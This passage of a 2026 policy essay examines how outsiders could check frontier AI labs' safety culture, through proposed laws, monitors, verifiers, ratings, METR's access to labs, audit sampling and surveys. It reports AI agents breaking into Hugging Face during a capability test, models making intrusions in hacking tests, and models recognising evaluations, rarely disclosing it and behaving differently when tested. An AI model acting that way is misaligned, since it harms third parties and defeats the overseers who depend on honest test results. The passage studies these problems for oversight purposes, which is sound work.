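One reason Anthropic gave was that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the science of testing was immature. It added that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry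 should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

The argument about rivals deserves serious consideration, but Anthropic's competitors were already well known when it made the promise in 2023. Outsiders could see that the text had changed but could not tell how far the stated reasons were what persuaded the company's leaders.

Under SB 53, the state can penalise a lab for breaking a strict promise in its framework, but not for replacing that promise with a weaker one. A lab that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law may even encourage weaker promises. Before 2026, a lab that wrote "we will test for six weeks" risked only embarrassment if it stopped after four days. Now it risks a penalty, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise, such as "we will test for an appropriate period".

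Only a rule written by someone other than the labs can fix this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations urged the Senate in September to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Such standards would also address Anthropic's argument about competitors, at least within the United States, because every lab there would have to stop at the same point.

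### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone outside the lab evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Who tests the models | What the government could require |
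|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |

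Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Under the draft, the regulator could make labs set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight, and so could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI without having to prove that anyone there intended the attack.

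*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican formally supports it. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, and labs can release several new models in that time.

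Another House draft, the Great American AI Act, would close part of the gap in incident reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the definition leaves out the category for models that deceive their developers, which the break-in came closest to meeting.

Outside checks may arrive sooner by other routes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the proposal will lapse unless the two chambers agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require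 independent AI evals*).

### Government evaluators compared with monitors

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would resemble the FAA's inspectors in Boeing's factories more than a court's monitor. They would be there before anything went wrong and would have no reason to leave, whereas a monitor arrives after a company has broken the law or settled a case and leaves when the term ends. A permanent presence is attractive because Gallo and colleagues found little lasting benefit once a monitor had left. Unlike Boeing, which chose the candidate for its compliance consultant, the lab also could not choose its evaluators.

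However, the evaluators Hashim and colleagues describe would test models, which is a different job from a monitor's. They might find that a model can help make a weapon without learning that a manager had ignored two earlier warnings about it. A monitor with powers like those at TD Bank could read those warnings and interview the people who wrote them. The final bill could combine both jobs by giving evaluators access to staff and internal messages. It would also need rules for running the tests safely, since the July break-in began during a test of the models' capabilities.

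Independence would also be a problem. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office. An administration could pressure evaluators who work for it to help a lab it favours or punish one it dislikes. A judge's monitor is better protected from such pressure. The NRC reduced the risk at Millstone by discussing the evidence at public meetings, and an AI regulator could publish its evaluators' main findings and its reasons for blocking or allowing a model.

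### Private verifiers and protection from lawsuits

The alternative is to let private organisations do the checking. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, in support of the FRONTIER Act. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, because he thinks technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Private firms may also find it easier than a government agency to match the salaries good AI researchers can earn.

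In some versions of this idea, a lab that passes gets protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill from 2025 that Fathom supported, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. The protection is meant to attract labs to a voluntary scheme. A lab that fears a ruinous lawsuit might accept much stricter checks in return.

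But the lab would normally choose and pay the verifier, and verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside firms the companies select. The regulator could assign verifiers to labs, collect the fees and withdraw the licence of any verifier that repeatedly missed serious problems. A temporary ban on other work for the lab, like the one in Little Harbor's contract, would also help.

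A lenient verifier would be more dangerous if its certificate protected labs from lawsuits. Under Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, a company has to prove to a court, after the harm, that its precautions were reasonable. A certificate could settle much of that question in advance and in private. It could also stop a case before the victims' lawyers obtained the lab's internal messages, which may be the only evidence that its managers overruled the testers. Full immunity would end the case, whereas a presumption that the lab took reasonable care would be less dangerous because victims could still try to prove otherwise.

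If legislators want to offer protection, the presumption is safer. They could also cancel the presumption for any lab that withheld a test result, a staff warning or an earlier incident from its verifier. The lab would then have a reason to show the verifier its most damaging evidence, because it would lose its protection by hiding it.

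## What evidence of a lab's safety culture an outsider could check

The table lists eight kinds of evidence about a frontier lab's safety culture that a court's monitor, a government evaluator or a private verifier could check. Getting most of it requires the lab's consent or a legal order, and managers who know that an outsider is coming could make any of it look better than it is.

| Evidence | What it shows | Access needed | How a lab could stage it | How to cross-check it |
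|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions and overruled objections | Whether warnings carry weight when a launch is near | Decision log, early drafts, messages between testers and managers | Record only mild objections that managers could easily accept | Ask testers what they objected to, then look for it in the log |
| Test records and time allowed | Whether the lab ran the tests it promised, and for how long | Raw logs with dates, and the launch schedule | Run easy tests for the full period | Rerun a few tests and compare dates with computing records |
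| Staff and computing power given to safety | What the lab gives up for safety | Team lists and computing allocations | Relabel product work as safety work | Check what the teams and machines did in a few random weeks |
| Pay and promotion criteria | Which behaviour the lab rewards | Bonus plans and promotion files | Add a safety line to the form and ignore it | Follow the careers of people who delayed a launch |
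| Concern reports and their handling | Whether people speak up, and what happens to them | Case files, with names hidden if necessary | Log trivial complaints and close them quickly | Call the people who complained |
| Confidential surveys | What staff believe about speaking up | Raw answers, held by an outsider | Coach staff, or pick a good week | Put the same questions to a new random sample |
| Departures and exit terms | Why people leave, and whether they may talk about it | List of leavers and their exit agreements | Pay leavers to keep quiet | Interview leavers after the lab frees them to speak |
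| Incident logs | How fast the lab notices trouble and reacts | Raw alerts, on-call notes, later reviews | Classify a serious incident as minor | Compare the log with the alerts and with other companies' reports |

Records that people made earlier for some other purpose, such as a computing bill or a chat about a deadline, are the hardest to stage. Spending is also good evidence because it involves a tradeoff that a written statement about safety doesn't: computers running safety tests can't be training the next model. Florida's allegation that OpenAI gave a safety team far less computing power than it had promised would therefore matter a great deal if records confirmed it.

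Courts have already used pay as evidence about a company. Hill and Shapira describe a 2023 Delaware case over the opioid epidemic, in which Walmart's directors and officers pointed to the company's programme for catching improper prescriptions. The judge looked at the incentives and ruled against them. Walmart had paid large bonuses to pharmacists who attracted opioid customers and had given the monitoring programme too little money. An outsider could similarly compare a lab's bonus plan for launching a model with its budget for testing it.

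### Did the safety review change anything?

Suppose a lab requires a safety team to review every model before release. An outsider can confirm that the rule exists by reading a copy of it, and that staff followed it by checking the dates to see that each review was finished before the release it covered. To confirm that a review changed a decision, the outsider needs the original plan, the reviewers' objection and the revised plan.

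Most public evidence about labs shows whether a procedure exists. Evidence that reviewers changed a decision is rare, and the best example is probably Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. Without knowing why the committee requested them, outsiders can't tell whether it had found a serious problem or only wanted more documentation.

A review team that has never stopped a release may be approving everything, or engineers may be fixing problems before the review because they expect the team to find them. Early drafts and withdrawn release requests would help show which is happening. A lab could also fake a safety delay by setting a launch date it never meant to keep, so an outsider should check the date against what the lab told customers and when it reserved computing capacity.

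An outsider could also check whether a safety decision still stood a month later. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to fire Sam Altman, but pressure from Microsoft and some 700 employees reversed the decision within days, as the law professor Stavros Gadinis recalls in Fortune. That dispute was about a chief executive, not a model release, but a safety decision could be reversed in the same way.

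### What the public can see now

The broadest public rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and the institute averaged the grades.

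| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
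| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At Meta, the contrast between whistleblowing policy and practice is more informative than the grade for either. The reviewers thought the written policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

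The grades are a rough guide. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though neither is much evidence of how it treats a worried tester. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on documents.

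The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its wide range of tests and outside testers, on evidence collected up to 3 June. By then an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the improvised message board that later figured in the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company, including the experts doing the grading, could have known about this warning.

Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the institute uses, rates the text of labs' published safety frameworks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose. Both can reveal a vague promise or a missing document, but a lab could score well on either while ignoring its testers.

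A few researchers have checked whether labs keep their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, the average was about half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. But the scores rest on public disclosures, so a zero could mean that a company had weak security or only that it hadn't disclosed its measures. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this is a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Outsiders can reliably confirm that a pledge changed by comparing the old and new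 versions, but they can't tell from the text whether the lab would have kept the old one.

Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and the other side can question them. But litigants choose the witnesses to suit their case. According to Gadinis's commentary, the federal jury in *Musk v. Altman* found in May 2026 that Elon Musk had sued too late, so the trial ended without a ruling on whether the testimony about OpenAI's leaders and safety practices was accurate.

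On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers charge that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic had already defended the February change by pointing to less careful rivals.

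Anyone can check these charges against share-offering documents, old versions of the policy and drafts of bills. But the charges are about strategy and candour, and most of the signatories have never worked at Anthropic, so the number of signatories is not evidence of how managers there respond to bad test results. Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. These positions are compatible because Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

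Former employees know more about a lab's daily life. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He thinks both companies care more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). One resignation is weak evidence, because people leave for many reasons and contented staff rarely announce they are staying. Better evidence would be whether safety researchers leave faster than colleagues of similar seniority, and what they say in private.

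Severance terms affect how much outsiders hear from former employees. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's post, repeats an allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for something similar. An outsider with access to the agreements could quickly settle such a dispute by reading them.

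### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Some labs have begun to let outsiders see more. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, worked with Anthropic under three quite different arrangements in 2026.

The lightest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but removed nothing. Document reviews can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) said that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about how much AI was speeding up AI research.

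Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This pilot examined the danger that AI agents used inside the labs might act against their developers' wishes, so it covered the models the labs were running internally as well as those they sold.

The closest arrangement to an outside check began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic had also signed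 a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer because, unlike Bromwich at Apple, METR has no judge to keep it in place. But METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that close ties have not led it to approve whatever the company does.

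Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents, doubts that labs are ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that an auditor needs a claim to check, and labs make few structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. She therefore wants labs to publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can develop standards before anyone relies on auditors' private judgement.

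Outsiders could start auditing a lab's conduct sooner than the danger of its models, because many questions about conduct have definite answers. For example, an auditor could check today whether a model's review finished before its release and whether a tester who asked for more time got it. The auditor would not need to know how risky the model was, but could not tell from these answers alone whether releasing it was safe.

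### How many decisions to check

An outsider with access to a lab's records still can't read all of them. Suppose the lab has logged 600 release decisions, including small updates and internal launches, and 12 of them skipped a required review. If the outsider picks 60 at random, the chance of avoiding those 12 is 588 in 600 on the first pick, then 587 in 599 on the second, and so on. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives about a 28 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the skipped reviews.

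Cutting that risk to 5 per cent takes a sample of about 132 decisions, more than a fifth of the log. Rarer lapses are harder to catch. If only three decisions had skipped the review, a sample of 60 would miss all three 73 per cent of the time, even though they might involve the most dangerous models.

Sampling more heavily from rushed periods can help an outsider find skipped reviews. Suppose 100 of the 600 decisions came in the last week before a big launch, including 10 of the 12 with skipped reviews. An outsider who checked 30 decisions from those weeks and 30 from the rest would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing all 12. If the skipped reviews were spread evenly, that chance would be about 26 per cent, which is no worse than with a random sample of 60. The plan would do worse than a random sample only if the rushed weeks had less than their share of skipped reviews.

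Sampling the log won't reveal decisions that nobody logged. To find those, an outsider needs a second list that staff can't easily bypass, such as a list of the models running on the company's servers. If 5 of 50 releases picked at random from the servers are missing from the log, the log probably covers about 90 per cent of releases. At that rate, a log of 600 releases would be missing about 67 others.

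After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three intrusions of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

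The company deserves credit for widening its search and publishing what it had missed. But reading more of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the fourth case, which came to light because an outsider had asked for the files.

### Do culture surveys predict accidents?

Europe's code of practice suggests anonymous staff surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and Boeing's expert panel relied partly on them. In other industries, workers who report a poor safety climate (their shared sense of how much managers care about safety) tend to have more injuries. But injuries also lower survey scores, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt rate their employer's safety lower. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that past injuries predicted a workplace's survey scores better than the scores predicted later injuries.

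They also found that scores were less closely linked to later injuries when the injuries were counted over a longer period. A good score last year may therefore predict little about a model released next year. The studies mostly cover frequent injuries, and a workplace can prevent falls and burns while overlooking the risk of a rare disaster.

Nobody has enough data to repeat this research on frontier labs, because there are only about a dozen of them and the disasters that matter most have not happened. Researchers could instead test whether a survey predicts smaller failures within a lab, for instance whether teams that say they fear speaking up are later found to have ignored more alerts. Until someone does, a survey is more useful for deciding whom to interview than for judging whether a lab is safe.

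Surveys also need care. In its May review, METR said that an Anthropic staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. A culture survey could have the same faults, and staff may also not believe it is anonymous. An outside team could at least choose the respondents itself, as Little Harbor did at Millstone.

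### Why testing the model is not enough

Testing a lab's models might seem simpler than examining its culture. If a model refuses to help with weapons and never tries to escape, the lab's culture may not seem to matter.

One difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would for a real user, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can develop this behaviour without anyone at the lab intending it.

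Models do not always disclose when they suspect they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier work by the institute, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model identified 72 per cent and disclosed this in 11 per cent.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where recognising the test did change what the model did. The company found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became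 safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount a good result.

Even a perfect test of a model wouldn't show how well the company manages safety. A clean result can't show what managers would have done with a bad result, or whether they will allow enough time to test the next model. Testing OpenAI's models also couldn't have shown who approved the restart before the Hugging Face attack. An outsider needs evidence about both the models and the management, because a lab with good managers can still build a dangerous model by mistake.

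### Secrets, lawyers and unwritten warnings

Labs have real trade secrets, which they can cite to keep evidence from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, particularly to anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but without the evidence, readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

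As in the OpenAI investigation, METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Every outside evaluator should insist on at least the right to do both. A regulator bound to secrecy could also read the full version, so that the lab would not make the final decision about what was confidential.

Access to private documents is valuable even when the public never sees them. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its best estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but an outsider who compared many public statements with their private versions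 could learn how candid a lab usually is.

Legal privilege is a harder barrier. In the United States it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and sharing them with an outsider can end the protection. A lab could have good reason to refuse to share them, but it could also abuse the rule by copying a lawyer into every awkward discussion. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a court can still obtain test results, dates and release approvals even if a lawyer has seen them. A lab could keep those facts in ordinary engineering records and give the outsider a list of the documents it withholds, with each one's date, author and reason for being withheld.

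Few people can judge a frontier model's tests, and many of them have worked at a lab, hope to, or have friends at one. But finding out whether managers punished a tester takes no knowledge of machine learning. People with experience handling staff complaints, like Little Harbor's team, are easier to find and have fewer ties to AI companies. A review team could pair them with a few technical experts, who would mainly check the tests.

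The most serious worry is that people at the lab will stop putting the best evidence in writing. If a tester's written warning could help convict the lab, managers may ask her to give it orally instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that thorough safety records reduce a careful developer's legal exposure. It cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can lower liability and make insurance easier to get. It also notes that following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932, a US court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio, although few tugs carried one, so a lab can't count on being excused because its rivals keep poor records too.

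Both views are partly right, because they concern different documents. A written warning helps the lab if it led to a new test and a reasoned decision, and hurts the lab if nobody answered it. A lab therefore has little to fear from writing warnings down unless it expects to ignore them, in which case it has a strong incentive to keep them oral. Keeping them oral can also carry legal risk, as it did when the Delaware court held missing records against Boeing's directors.

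A lab could also require each tester, after every test, to write down what she had not had time to check and what worried her most, and require a named manager to reply before the release. If everyone had to do this, one person's warning would no longer look like disloyalty. An open question would no longer look like an admission of guilt either, since no honest developer can claim to have answered every one. Nicole Diaz, a compliance lawyer at OpenAI, has compared claiming to have dealt with every systemic risk of an AI system to claiming to have predicted every possible chess game, according to Compliance Week's *OpenAI's Nicole Diaz*. If a lab's forms never recorded a doubt, an outsider should start by interviewing the people who filled them in.
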